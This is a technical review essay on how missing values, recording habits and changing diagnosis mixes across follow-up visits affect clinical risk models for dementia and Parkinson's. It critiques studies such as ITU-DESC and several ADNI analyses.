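Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, tried to stop their model from learning anything from missingness. ITU-DESC, the Istanbul Technical University Dementia Risk Score, uses a single assessment at ages 40 to 69 to estimate a person's chance of later developing dementia. The data come from 500,410 UK Biobank participants who did not have dementia when they joined. Over a median of 16.6 years, 11,380 (2.27%) developed it.

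Missing values predict dementia in this cohort. Of the final model's 38 predictors, 37 have missing values. All 37 were missing more often in people who later developed dementia, and for 33 the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation, ethnicity, recruitment year and assessment centre. One of the strongest associations was for a timed pairs-matching test in the study's cognitive assessment. Of the 19,706 people with no recorded time for its second round, 5.9% developed dementia, compared with 2.1% of everyone else. The difference was smaller for a liver enzyme measured in blood, where 2.7% of people with a missing value developed dementia, compared with 2.2% of everyone else.

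Kavaklı and Tek reduced 32,612 columns to 7,977 candidate variables. They removed fields that could reveal the outcome, such as hospital records that might contain a dementia diagnosis, and fields that mainly described the study's procedures, such as assessment-centre timestamps. UK Biobank stores answers like "Do not know" as ordinary numbers, often −1 or −3, so the team recoded almost 4 million of these as missing. They also recoded pairs-matching times of zero, which mean that the person didn't finish the test, because a model would otherwise have treated those people as the fastest.

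A missing age at death for a participant's mother usually means that she is alive. These participants therefore received a code below the lowest real age, which kept the missing values identifiable.

The team filled all the remaining gaps with values drawn at random from participants who had one (random hot-deck imputation). A randomly drawn value looks like any recorded value, whereas filling gaps with the average would have given thousands of people exactly the same number, which a tree could isolate and use as a missing indicator. The draws also affected which variables seemed useful, so the team repeated the whole selection with ten sets of draws. Each run produced a set of between 40 and 59 variables, and only 29 variables appeared in all ten. The team kept the 38 variables selected in at least eight runs.

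Random draws make the real measurements less predictive too. In the clinic that tests a random fifth of its patients, 35% of the tested patients are positive, so random draws also label about 35% of the 800 untested patients "positive". Of the resulting 350 positives, 110 have dementia, so the model learns that a positive result means a 31% risk instead of 57%. It then labels everyone as mildly impaired, and its recall for dementia falls from 16% to zero. The damage is much smaller when few values are missing. With a missing rate of 10%, a positive result would still mean a 54% risk. Most of the 38 predictors in ITU-DESC have missing rates below 10%, and the highest is 17.8%, for the number of copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

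### A rare outcome, and the comparison with simpler scores

Although dementia was rare in the cohort, Kavaklı and Tek used neither class weights nor resampling. They trained gradient-boosted trees on data with the natural class frequencies, then adjusted the predicted risks to match observed frequencies in the development data. In the 50,041 people set aside for testing, 1,138 of whom developed dementia, the average predicted risk and the observed frequency were both 2.27%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that resampling inflates predicted risks, so this agreement is what one would hope for from a model trained without it. However, the test was fairly easy because the test group was a random tenth of the same cohort.

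The main measure was average precision. Precision is the share of people above a decision threshold who go on to develop the disease, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. A model with no information has an average precision equal to the frequency of the disease, here 0.023, so scores from cohorts with different frequencies are not comparable.

| Score | How it treats gaps here | Average precision | AUC |
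|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-DESC | Random draws | 0.138 | 0.853 |
| UKB-DRP, a tree-based model also built on UK Biobank | Trees accept the gaps | 0.127 | 0.847 |
| UKB-DRP | Random draws | 0.118 | 0.841 |
| UKBDRS, a regression score from UK Biobank | Random draws | 0.102 | 0.825 |
| DRS, a score for primary care | Random draws | 0.064 | 0.789 |

Two older scores, CAIDE and ANU-ADRI, had average precisions of 0.044 and 0.032. Age accounts for much of the predictive performance. A model with age as its only input had an AUC of 0.799 and an average precision of 0.076, at least as good as DRS. Adding the other 37 predictors raised these to 0.854 and 0.142. These last two values differ slightly from those in the table because they were calculated before the risks were adjusted.

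The published comparison fills in missing values with the same random draws for every score. This is consistent, but it disadvantages scores designed to handle missing values differently. UKBDRS, for instance, requires complete records, and here about a sixth of the participants were given another person's APOE result. The paper acknowledges that model structure alone does not explain the differences between the scores. ITU-DESC's lead over UKB-DRP in average precision is 0.021 when both use random draws, but 0.011 when UKB-DRP can use missingness as its designers intended.

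UKB-DRP showed a gain (0.118 to 0.127) when missing values were left visible to the model instead of being filled with random draws. Kavaklı and Tek attribute this gain to informative missingness, but some of it may come from avoiding the noise of the random draws. Testing random draws with missingness indicators added would have separated the two effects.

Whether the gaps in UK Biobank are an artefact is also debatable. If a blood result is missing because the laboratory lost a sample, a model should probably ignore that. But someone who can't finish a memory test may already be showing an early symptom, and ITU-DESC replaces the missing time with another participant's, most likely a healthy one's. The paper acknowledges that the strongest signals came from unfinished tests and unanswered questions, but it withheld all the gaps because artefacts and symptoms could not be reliably separated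 in advance. It had already made such a judgement about living mothers, though, and could have done the same for the pairs-matching test.

### When indicators help and when they harm

Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, tested missing indicators by simulation. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. They fitted logistic regressions to half the patients and tested the models on the other half. There were two correlated predictors, one of which was missing for 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of patients. Depending on the scenario, the chance of a missing value was the same for everyone or varied with the other predictor, the missing value itself or the outcome. They repeated each of the 864 combinations of settings 200 times.

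The team filled the gaps in x₁ with either multiple imputation or regression imputation, which predicts a single value from the other predictor. They fitted each model without a missingness indicator, with one, and with an extra term that let the slope of x₁ differ between observed and imputed values. They tested each model both when doctors could leave x₁ blank and when they had to supply it.

Adding missingness indicators usually made little difference. They helped most when missingness depended on the outcome and doctors could leave the predictor blank. Predictions were then more accurate than those of a model built on complete data, because missingness carried information about the disease that the predictors lacked. When indicators were combined with regression imputation, the model overfitted slightly, and some of its predicted risks were very close to 0 or 1.

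The same indicators made predictions worse when missingness depended on the outcome but doctors had to supply every value to use the model. In these simulations, sick patients were more likely to have missing values, so the model learned to associate a recorded value with lower risk. When every patient had a recorded value, the predicted risks were therefore too low on average. Models using regression imputation also overfitted severely, while those using multiple imputation generally did not.

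Sisk and colleagues concluded that adding a missing-value indicator does no harm when values are missing at random or for reasons that depend only on recorded values. Their models had at most five predictor terms and were fitted to data that included about 500 patients with the disease. A hospital study with 50 patients with the disease and an indicator for each of 20 variables could overfit far more easily, a risk they mention.

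They kept the cause of missing values the same between development and use. But requiring doctors to supply every value is itself a missingness shift, because a model trained on data with missing values is then used on patients with complete data.

### When a clinic changes whom it tests

The same thing happens if the hypothetical clinic, where doctors had been choosing whom to test, starts testing everyone. The patients and the biomarker stay the same, but having a result no longer means that a doctor chose to test the patient.

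| Biomarker result | Risk of dementia while doctors choose whom to test | Risk of dementia once everyone has the test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87% | 57% |
| Negative | 29% | 8% |
| Not tested | 16% | (nobody) |

A model trained before the change still predicts 87% and 29%. Its predicted risks add up to 496 cases of dementia per 1,000 patients, when there are 250. Its AUC is 0.80 and its recall is 80% for both diagnoses, the same as a retrained model's, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would not notice the error. A doctor who ordered a scan for anyone with a predicted risk above 25% would now scan every patient.

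Removing the indicator doesn't solve the problem. A model fitted only to the tested patients also learns risks of 87% and 29%, because doctors chose which patients to test. Multiple imputation works here if it uses the diagnosis. It assigns a positive result to about 80% of the untested patients with dementia and about 20% of those without, which recovers the correct risks of 57% and 8%.

In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of mismatch more systematically. They simulated 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. The outcome occurred in 20% of patients, and one of the two predictors was missing for 10%, 20% or 50%. They used five causes of missingness and let the cause differ between the two datasets. Combined with the other settings, this gave 600 scenarios, each repeated 100 times.

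The methods for handling missing values were deleting incomplete records, filling in the average, regression imputation, multiple imputation with or without the outcome, and pattern sub-models. Pattern sub-models are separate models for each combination of available predictors, so a patient without the biomarker gets a prediction from a model that never used it. For each way of using the finished model, the team checked how much worse it performed than the true model and whether validation estimated its performance accurately.

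For models that require doctors to supply every value, multiple imputation that included the outcome was the best general choice for both development and validation. It still worked when missingness depended on the outcome and the other predictor, whereas deleting incomplete records did not. When missingness depended on the missing value as well as the outcome, every imputation method produced a model that performed worse than the true model, especially in calibration.

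The paper is inconsistent about validation in this last case. It describes every method as biased, but in one of its examples, which has the same kind of missingness in the validation data, multiple imputation that included the outcome was unbiased.

If doctors can leave values blank when using a model, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend handling missing values the same way in development, validation and use. This follows partly from their definition of validation bias, which compares the measured performance with the performance under the method doctors will use, so validating with that method has zero bias by definition. The more informative findings are how often other methods gave misleading results, and that the bias depended mainly on how researchers filled gaps during validation, not on how they had built the model. A hospital checking someone else's model should therefore fill gaps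 the way its own doctors will.

The results were similar when the cause of the missing values changed between development and validation. Refitting the imputation model on the validation data reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The team repeated the exercise on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. A measure of lung function was missing for 18% of the 6,600. When regression or multiple imputation was to be used at the bedside, validating with either method gave close agreement, while filling in averages or deleting incomplete records gave quite large differences. The registry had already deleted every variable with more than 20% missing, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are. The team also had no complete version of the data, so they could not test the rule for models that require every value.

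Tsvetanova and colleagues point to a mismatch in QRISK, a widely used British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits patients with complete data, but the tool fills in averages when a doctor leaves something blank. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that a tool used for patients with and without complete data should ideally have two models. They also note that a model can cause its own missingness shift, because doctors may order a neglected test more often if the model shows that it is important.

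### Weekday models on weekend patients

In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of recording habits in real medical records. They use "clinical presence" to mean the contact between patients and staff that produces those records. A clinical presence shift is a change in that contact, so it includes missingness shift and changes in how often staff take measurements.

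The data cover 31,692 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital. The models used 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict how long patients would survive after that. The team compared patients admitted between Friday evening and Sunday evening with everyone else. On average, weekend patients had fewer glucose tests in the first day (2.5 against 3.3) but slightly more magnesium tests (1.9 against 1.7). They were also more likely to die (15.2% against 12.7%).

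The team trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both sets on the same people. They measured performance with the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but for survival times. It is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner has the higher predicted risk.

| What the model uses | Weekend patients: weekend-trained | Weekend patients: weekday-trained | Weekday patients: weekday-trained | Weekday patients: weekend-trained |
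|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value of each test | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 0.706 |
| All values in order, ignoring gaps and timing | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Values averaged hour by hour | 0.680 | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| Last values and the number of tests | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.722 |
| Values, missing indicators and time since the last test | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| The same, with a memory that fades between tests (GRU-D) | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
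| Values, indicators and times, with extra training to predict the next tests (DeepJoint) | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.726 |

Jeanselme and colleagues' own model, DeepJoint, learns to predict survival along with when staff will next order tests and which ones. They conclude that ignoring recording patterns hurts both accuracy and transfer, and that DeepJoint transfers best.

The results for weekend patients are too noisy to support the ranking. The standard deviations of the scores are about 0.02, larger than most of the gaps between models. The effect of transfer is measured as an absolute difference in score, averaged over resampled test sets, so it can't be zero in practice. DeepJoint scored 0.703 with and without transfer, yet its measured effect is 0.011, and the other models' effects range from 0.011 to 0.020.

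The results for weekday patients are more reliable because the group is larger, and their standard deviations are about 0.006. The model that didn't use gaps or timing lost 0.022 when trained on weekend patients, more than any other model. The model with hourly averages, which also leaves out recording patterns, lost nothing, though its score was lower to begin with. These results contradict the common assumption that leaving out recording habits makes a model portable, but they don't show that such models always transfer worse.

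The weekend comparison is limited because weekend patients are sicker, so the difference from weekdays isn't purely a change in recording. The transfer results also measure only ranking, not calibration.

### Should a prediction use the gaps at all?

Catoire and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from researchers aiming at two different probabilities. With M again standing for the pattern of gaps, X_obs for the recorded values and Y for the outcome, these are:

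- ignoring the pattern: P(Y | X_obs)
- using the pattern: P(Y | X_obs, M)

The two probabilities are equal if the missingness pattern adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded values. In the clinic where doctors choose whom to test, the first is 57% and the second is 87% for a patient with a positive biomarker. For an untested patient, they are 25% and 16%. Both are valid, but a model can match at most one of them when they differ.

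The probability that uses the pattern of missing values is the better forecast as long as the clinic's testing habits stay the same. It is also easier to learn, because a flexible model can estimate it whatever the reason values are missing. The probability that ignores the pattern would stay valid if testing habits changed, but learning it requires an assumption about why values are missing, such as that doctors' choices depended only on things in the data. Multiple imputation is meant to estimate this second probability, and its estimate can be wrong when values are missing not at random. A team that chooses the second probability therefore gives up accuracy under current practice for robustness that it can't verify from its own data.

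The case against using missingness as a predictor is strongest for a score that will be used in other settings, like ITU-DESC, whose users may collect data very different from UK Biobank's. But filling the gaps with random draws is a poor way to avoid using them. When the gaps were random and both probabilities were 57%, random draws gave 31%. Multiple imputation would have kept more of the relationship between the variables. Kavaklı and Tek rejected it partly because it relies on patterns across variables that may be specific to the cohort, and partly because they would have had to refit it at every step of variable selection.

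Using missingness as a predictor is easiest to justify when a model runs inside one hospital's record system, because the hospital can track how often doctors order each test and recalibrate the model when that changes. Even there, a value missing because of the patient, such as an unfinished memory test, is more likely to keep the same relationship to the outcome than one missing because the laboratory was closed.

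ITU-DESC has not been tested outside UK Biobank, so the benefit of hiding the gaps is still hypothetical, while the comparison with UKB-DRP suggests that hiding them slightly reduces performance. The existing data would allow a partial test. UK Biobank assessed its participants at 22 centres, and the authors gave each centre a similar share of the development and test groups. Training on some centres and testing on the others, with the gaps hidden and then visible, would show whether the information in the gaps carries over from one centre to another.

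## How the mix of diagnoses changes over follow-up visits

When the hypothetical clinic started testing everyone, only its recording habits changed. In a study that follows people for years, the patients change too. Some become ill, some stop coming, and the organisers stop inviting others. The share of people with each diagnosis therefore differs from visit to visit, and a model trained on all the visits together learns an average mix that may not match any single visit.

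### Who joins ADNI and who comes back

US government agencies, drug companies and non-profit organisations launched ADNI in 2003, according to *For debate*, a paper on prevention trials. The organisers set recruitment targets for each diagnosis in advance. For the first phase, ADNI1, the targets were 200 people with normal cognition, 400 with mild cognitive impairment and 200 with early Alzheimer's disease. *Evaluating trajectories of episodic memory in normal cognition and mild cognitive impairment* gives the enrolment as 229, 397 and 189. For the newest phase, ADNI4, a project description from the Mayo Clinic gives a target of about 500 new participants, of whom 40% would be unimpaired, 40% mildly impaired and 20% with dementia. The mix at the first visit is therefore a recruitment decision and a poor guide to how common each diagnosis is in a memory clinic.

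The visit schedule depends on the diagnosis. In ADNI1, people who joined with mild impairment had visits every six months for three years, then yearly. People who joined with normal cognition moved to yearly visits after the first year. Later phases have their own schedules, and ADNI's *Schedules and rollovers* separates new participants from "rollover" participants, who continue from an earlier phase.

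According to ADNI, the plan for its second phase, ADNI-GO, was to follow about 500 people from ADNI1 for two more years, all from the normal and late mild impairment groups. The plan doesn't mention people who had joined with dementia. Those who joined with mild impairment could presumably stay if they later developed dementia, so most people with dementia at the later visits probably developed it during the study.

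### The counts at each visit

*Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction Based on Manifold Mapping* (Hong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used MRI scans and cognitive scores from ADNI to predict diagnoses over five years. The table gives the study's count of each diagnosis, leaving out month 54, which had one participant.

| Visit | Normal | Mild impairment | Dementia | Total | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
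| Baseline | 402 | 760 | 248 | 1,410 | 29% / 54% / 18% |
| Month 6 | 377 | 699 | 281 | 1,357 | 28% / 52% / 21% |
| Month 12 | 401 | 639 | 332 | 1,372 | 29% / 47% / 24% |
| Month 18 | 9 | 196 | 82 | 287 | 3% / 68% / 29% |
| Month 24 | 348 | 432 | 285 | 1,065 | 33% / 41% / 27% |
| Month 36 | 152 | 177 | 102 | 431 | 35% / 41% / 24% |
| Month 48 | 167 | 159 | 95 | 421 | 40% / 38% / 23% |
| Month 60 | 52 | 35 | 8 | 95 | 55% / 37% / 8% |

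Mild impairment is the most common diagnosis until month 36. Normal cognition is slightly more common at month 48 and much more common at month 60. A model that called everyone mildly impaired would be right for 54% of people at baseline, 41% at month 24 and 37% at month 60. A model that called everyone normal would be right for 29% at baseline and 55% at month 60. Hong and colleagues average their precision and recall over the three diagnoses, so readers can't see the results for the eight people with dementia at the last visit.

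*Multi-Task Learning with Feature-Similarity Laplacian Graphs for Predicting Alzheimer's Disease Progression* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also drew on ADNI but had a very different mix of diagnoses.

| Visit | Dementia, Hong and colleagues | Dementia, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 248 (18%) | 315 (21%) |
| Month 6 | 281 (21%) | 265 (20%) |
| Month 12 | 332 (24%) | 366 (27%) |
| Month 24 | 285 (27%) | 132 (12%) |
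| Month 36 | 102 (24%) | 0 |
| Month 48 | 95 (23%) | 0 |

The second dataset has 277 people with mild impairment and 155 with normal cognition at month 36, and 172 and 117 at month 48. (Its printed total for month 48 is 432, but the class counts add up to 289.)

Recall for dementia is undefined at the last two visits because they include no dementia cases. Xu and colleagues predict cognitive test scores instead of diagnoses, so they can still compute an error at those visits. They report that their method's advantage on one of the two tests grows at months 36 and 48, and they attribute this to better handling of sparse data. But the people with the worst scores are absent from those visits, so the late results can't show how well the method works for them.

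### Design, departures and exclusions

Study design explains almost all of the drop at month 18. The normal group falls from 401 people at month 12 to 9 at month 18, then rises to 348 at month 24, because people who joined with normal cognition had no visit scheduled at month 18. The nine probably joined with mild impairment and improved. The dementia group also falls from 332 to 82, then rises to 285, which suggests that people who joined with dementia had no visit at month 18 either.

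The early rise in dementia comes from disease progression. The number of participants with dementia grows by 84 in the first year, although the total number of participants falls by 38. Unless some people with dementia missed the baseline visit, at least 84 participants must have progressed to dementia during that year. The number is probably higher, since some people with dementia will have left.

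Dropout is harder to measure. Hong and colleagues give a missing rate that rises from 16.9% at one year to 39.2% at five years. This can't be the share of the original participants who were absent, because only 95 of the 1,410 were present at month 60, which makes 93% absent. That 93% includes people who withdrew or died, people whose protocol had no visit then, and people who joined too recently to have reached their fifth year. ADNI's *Data Collection* also notes that some follow-up happens by phone, by post or online, notably during the COVID-19 pandemic, which can leave a questionnaire on file but no scan.

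Between months 48 and 60, the normal group shrinks by 69%, the mildly impaired group by 78% and the dementia group by 92%. Sicker people may find the visits too hard, or the protocols may have left them out, and the counts don't show which.

The researchers' own exclusions can also change the mix. Hong and colleagues removed everyone with only a baseline scan or with fewer than three follow-ups, which disproportionately excludes people who leave early. Xu and colleagues removed people without a baseline MRI and scan measurements that failed quality control. Neither step explains why Xu and colleagues report no dementia cases from month 36, since Hong and colleagues found about 100 at each of those visits in the same study. The zeros would make sense if Xu and colleagues had grouped people by their diagnosis on joining, because ADNI planned longer follow-up only for the two groups without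 dementia. But their dementia count rises from 315 at baseline to 366 at month 12, which can't happen if the labels never change and everyone has a baseline record. The table may mix two ways of labelling, or contain a mistake.

The comparison at month 24 gives a rough idea of how much these choices matter. Dementia is 27% of one dataset and 12% of the other, a gap of 15 percentage points, while two years of follow-up changed the share within the first dataset by only 9 points. Neither paper includes the table needed to separate the effects of design, dropout and exclusions exactly. For each baseline diagnosis, it would show how many people at each visit attended, missed a scheduled visit, had no visit scheduled or were removed by the researchers.

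Some exclusions leave a mix of diagnoses that is meaningless for prediction, even if they suit another purpose. *Trajectories and timing of accelerated decline in specific memory domains*, a 2026 study of how memory fades before Alzheimer's, kept only the 382 ADNI participants who went on to develop the disease. A model trained on that group to predict who will develop Alzheimer's would predict it for everyone.

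### One set of findings, three different risks

Suppose a patient's findings (memory scores, a scan, a blood test) are twice as likely in dementia as in mild impairment, and normal cognition is already ruled out. In Hong and colleagues' data, the odds of dementia at baseline are 248 to 760 before the findings and 496 to 760 after them, a probability of 39%. With the same findings, the odds are 570 to 432 (57%) at month 24 and 16 to 35 (31%) at month 60.

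The correction of Saerens and colleagues gives the same answers without using the patient's findings again. Among patients with either of these two diagnoses, the share with dementia rises from 24.6% at baseline to 39.7% at month 24, so the correction multiplies the model's 39% for dementia by 39.7/24.6 and its 61% for mild impairment by 60.3/75.4. Rescaling the two results to sum to 100% gives a dementia risk of 57%. A model trained at baseline and used unchanged at month 24 would label this patient mildly impaired, although dementia is more likely. At month 60 the label would be correct again, but the model's estimate of dementia risk would be too high.

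The month-60 figure is based on eight cases of dementia. With five cases the risk would be 22%, and with eleven it would be 39%.

The 31% risk also depends on who attended the month 60 visit. If dementia and mild impairment were as common at month 60 as at month 24 among everyone who had joined, but people with dementia were only about a third as likely to attend, that alone would lower the risk from 57% to 31%. The 31% would then be correct for people who came to the visit, but a doctor assessing the whole group, including those who stayed at home, should use 57%. Correcting for the frequencies at each visit fits the predictions to the people who attended, which is fine for forecasting what the study will record next but can be badly wrong for a clinic.

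### What happens when the diagnosis is missing

Records with no diagnosis can't be used for ordinary training or for scoring predictions. Moghaddami and colleagues deleted such records, about 30% of their ADNI rows. Deleting them is harmless if the diagnosis is equally likely to be missing for everyone, but harmful if people with dementia are less likely to have one recorded.

Suppose the hypothetical clinic, with 750 mildly impaired patients and 250 with dementia, has the biomarker for everyone but the follow-up diagnosis for only 90% of the mildly impaired patients and 50% of those with dementia. The training data then contain 675 and 125 people, so dementia appears to affect 16% of the clinic's patients instead of 25%. A positive biomarker now means a 43% risk of dementia (100 of 235) instead of 57%, so the model labels everyone as mildly impaired. Its accuracy on the patients with a diagnosis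 is 84%, compared with 80% for a model trained on all the diagnoses. Its probabilities also look perfectly calibrated, because the test set leaves out the 125 people with dementia who have no follow-up diagnosis.

Inverse-probability weighting is meant to undo this. Each record with a diagnosis gets a weight of one divided by its chance of having a diagnosis, so that it also represents similar people without one. Here a dementia record would count 1/0.5 = 2 times and a mild-impairment record 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. The weighted totals are 250 for dementia and 750 for mild impairment, and the risk after a positive biomarker returns to 57%.

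The 0.5 and the 0.9 are hard to estimate because they depend on the missing diagnoses. A researcher who knows only that 800 of the 1,000 patients have a diagnosis would give each of those 800 a weight of 1.25, which would leave the mix of diagnoses unchanged. The method works if something on file, such as an unfinished memory test, explains why people with dementia are less likely to have a diagnosis. It also needs at least a few diagnosed people of every type. Weighting cannot restore the normal group at month 18 or the dementia cases missing from Xu and colleagues' later visits, because the data include nobody from those groups at those visits.

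### A Parkinson's registry that weights its records

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the Canadian Open Parkinson Network (C-OPN), a research registry. Of its 3,541 participants, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy controls, 171 were in an "atypical" group and 107 had no usable diagnosis. Most people in the atypical group had related disorders such as multiple system atrophy, but the group also included people with frontotemporal dementia and essential tremor. Unlike the ADNI analysis, this one uses a single record per person, so it involves missing diagnoses but not follow-up visits.

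The typical participant lacked 75.6% of the values for the main set of 833 candidate variables, and the typical healthy control lacked 92.4%.

The weights enter one of the study's five models, a penalised regression that estimates the probability of each diagnosis. The team fills the gaps with random draws, as Kavaklı and Tek did, but adds missing indicators and repeats the draws 20 times for the final fit. The loss for one person is the average over the 20 versions of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded diagnosis. The total loss is a weighted average over people, plus a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and removes weak variables. Each person's weight is:

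w = [n ÷ (3 × n_class)] × κ × [1 ÷ ρ]

The first factor is a class weight, where n is the number of people in training and n_class is the number who share this person's diagnosis. With the registry's frequencies, it is about 0.4 for Parkinson's, 2.8 for healthy controls and 6.7 for the atypical group. The factor κ applies only to the atypical group and is tuned to 1, 1.5 or 2. The last factor is the inverse-probability weight, where ρ is the estimated chance that this person's diagnosis is on file. The team sets a minimum of 0.05 for ρ, so this factor can't exceed 20.

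The team estimates ρ with a logistic regression fitted to the diagnosed and undiagnosed training records. Its only inputs are which variables have a recorded value, so two people with the same forms completed get the same ρ even if one has severe symptoms and the other has none. The method assumes that, among people with the same variables missing, whether a diagnosis is on file is unrelated to what the diagnosis is. It also assumes that everyone had some chance of getting a diagnosis and that the regression is correct.

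Bi and colleagues check how sensitive their results are to the first of these assumptions. In 15 further versions of the model, they vary how the gaps in the measurements are filled and shift the log-odds of having a diagnosis by 0.5 in either direction, for Parkinson's or for the atypical group. This is a reasonable check, but the shifts barely change most people's weights. Only 3% of participants lack a diagnosis, so ρ should be around 0.95 or higher for most people. A shift of −0.5 lowers a ρ of 0.95 to 0.92 and raises the weight from 1.05 to 1.09. It matters more for a person with a ρ of 0.2, whose weight goes from 5 to 7.6, but few people can have a ρ that low. By contrast, the class weights make a person in the atypical group count about 17 times as much as a person with Parkinson's, even when κ is 1.

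If all 107 people with missing diagnoses belonged to the smallest group, its share of the registry would rise from 5% to 8%.

The regression also applies a 50% missingness cut-off, which at least limits how much random draws distort sparse variables. The typical person in the registry lacks three-quarters of the values.

### What the registry study found

The study's main predictions come from a different pair of models, which don't use these weights. Bi and colleagues tested several ways of reporting the results. One reports only the most likely diagnosis. Another reports a list of diagnoses using conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off for each diagnosis based on patients set aside for the purpose. The cut-offs should keep the true diagnosis on the list for 95% of patients in the atypical group and 90% in the other two. A third makes a list from each of 21 models or sets of assumptions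 and merges the lists. Sixteen of the 21 use inverse-probability weights.

| What the study reports | Parkinson's | Atypical group | Healthy controls | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis | 98.6% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 1 |
| List from the main models | 93.1% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 1.85 |
| Merged list from all 21 | 98.7% | 100% | over 99% | 2.29 |

The percentages show how many people with each diagnosis have that diagnosis in their report. The first row shows the usual bias toward the most common class. Accuracy is 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for diagnosing everyone with Parkinson's, and balanced accuracy is 55.4%. During development, the same two models had balanced accuracies of 71% and 72%. The 55.4% figure was measured after adjusting their probabilities to fit the natural frequencies of the diagnoses, which probably explains much of the drop.

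The lists raise the share of atypical patients whose diagnosis is included from 10% to 98% or 100%, but they do this by including that diagnosis for almost everyone. The models give most atypical patients a low probability of their own diagnosis, so the cut-off has to be low as well, and the diagnosis ends up on 97.5% of the merged lists. In the quarter of records with the greatest information deficit, 96.5% of the merged lists contain all three diagnoses and therefore rule out nothing. A doctor would learn more from such a list than from a wrong label, because it shows that the data can't separate the groups. However, the lists don't identify the atypical patients. When a stricter version of the lists contained only the atypical diagnosis, it was wrong 60% of the time.

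Bi and colleagues don't score the weighted models separately, so we can't tell from their study whether the weights helped. Merging more lists can only make the combined list longer, and the 107 people the weights are meant to represent have no diagnosis to check the predictions against.

ADNI would be a better test of the method. Far more diagnoses are missing, so the weights would have more to correct. Earlier visits also record each person's previous diagnosis and test scores, which probably help predict who will miss the next visit. The risk is that people skip a visit because they have got worse since the last one, which earlier records can't capture.

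### Giving everyone the same follow-up

Unequal follow-up can also make a model look too good. Bondade (2026) found this in *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* when predicting which ADNI participants with mild impairment would develop dementia. Of the 741 people studied, 240 developed it within four years. The model's inputs include how each person's test scores and brain volumes changed over several visits, as well as the number of visits.

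The first version of the model placed no common limit on follow-up and had an AUC of 0.934. When Bondade cut everyone's records at four years, the AUC fell to 0.833 and the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, rose from 0.107 to 0.153. No other correction had nearly as large an effect. The model could probably infer the outcome from the length of a person's record. A person can be recorded as dementia-free for ten years only if they are followed for ten years, so a long record indicates that the person did not develop dementia.

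The next correction removed all visits after a dementia diagnosis. The AUC rose to 0.852, although removing these visits should have lowered it because they reveal the outcome. It possibly rose because converters' records now stopped at conversion, which made them shorter again and restored some of the predictive value of the number of visits. Bondade's most influential input, a measure of how irregular a person's course is, partly reflects how many visits the person had. Dividing it by a function of the visit count lowered its AUC as a single predictor only from 0.704 to 0.688, so most of its predictive value seems to come from something other than the visit count. The final AUC of 0.859 may still be somewhat too high, as a stricter way of choosing the inputs gave 0.840.

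The four-year limit is only a maximum. Bondade kept anyone with at least two visits and six months of observation, so a person who left after a year without dementia seems to count as a non-converter, even if they developed it in year two. Survival models avoid this problem by treating such a person as free of dementia only up to their last visit. Bondade also fitted two kinds of survival model, with C-indices of 0.80 and 0.83.

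The cap also doesn't correct for differences in recruitment. In ADNI1, 50.6% of the people in this analysis converted, compared with 17.8% in the later phases, which also recruited people with early mild impairment. Early impairment progresses to Alzheimer's at 2–3% a year and late impairment at 15–18%. A model trained on ADNI1 still ranked the later participants well, with an AUC of 0.873, but its probabilities were wrong. If only the share of people who converted had changed, a predicted risk of 50% should have been about 17%.

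Bondade describes the model as overconfident on the later participants because its calibration slope was 2.06. By the usual definition, a slope above 1 means the model is underconfident, with predicted risks too close together. Refitting the probabilities on half of the later participants improved the Brier score on the other half from 0.140 to 0.117 and left the AUC at 0.851. The slope fell from 1.72 to 0.68, so the correction probably overshot, although with only 206 people in the test half, the slope's uncertainty range just reaches 1.

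## Next-visit diagnosis with natural and balanced training data

At most follow-up visits, people get the same diagnosis as last time. A model can therefore be accurate overall by repeating the last diagnosis, but it will miss everyone who is getting worse. Moghaddami and colleagues tested five neural networks for this problem on ADNI data. They trained each network once on the natural mix of stable patients and converters and once on an equal mix, and reported its accuracy for the two groups separately.

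### One sequence per person

The team turned each person's history into one sequence of visits, ending at the visit where the diagnosis first worsened or, if it never did, at the person's last visit. The model receives every visit except the final one and predicts the diagnosis at that one. This gave 1,222 stable sequences and 405 converter sequences, so a rule that always predicts "no change" is right for 75% of people.

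Of the 405 converters, 70 went from normal cognition to mild impairment. The other 335 developed dementia, so a model that missed all 70 early converters could still be right for 83% of converters. The paper doesn't report results for the two groups separately.

The 25% share of converters comes from how the team built the sequences. Someone with four visits in the mildly impaired stage and a fifth with dementia contributes only the prediction for the fifth visit, when the diagnosis changes, and not the three earlier predictions, when it stayed the same. The paper puts the yearly rate of progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's at 10–15%, or about 5–8% per six-month visit, so a clinic would see a much smaller share of converters at each visit than this test set contains.

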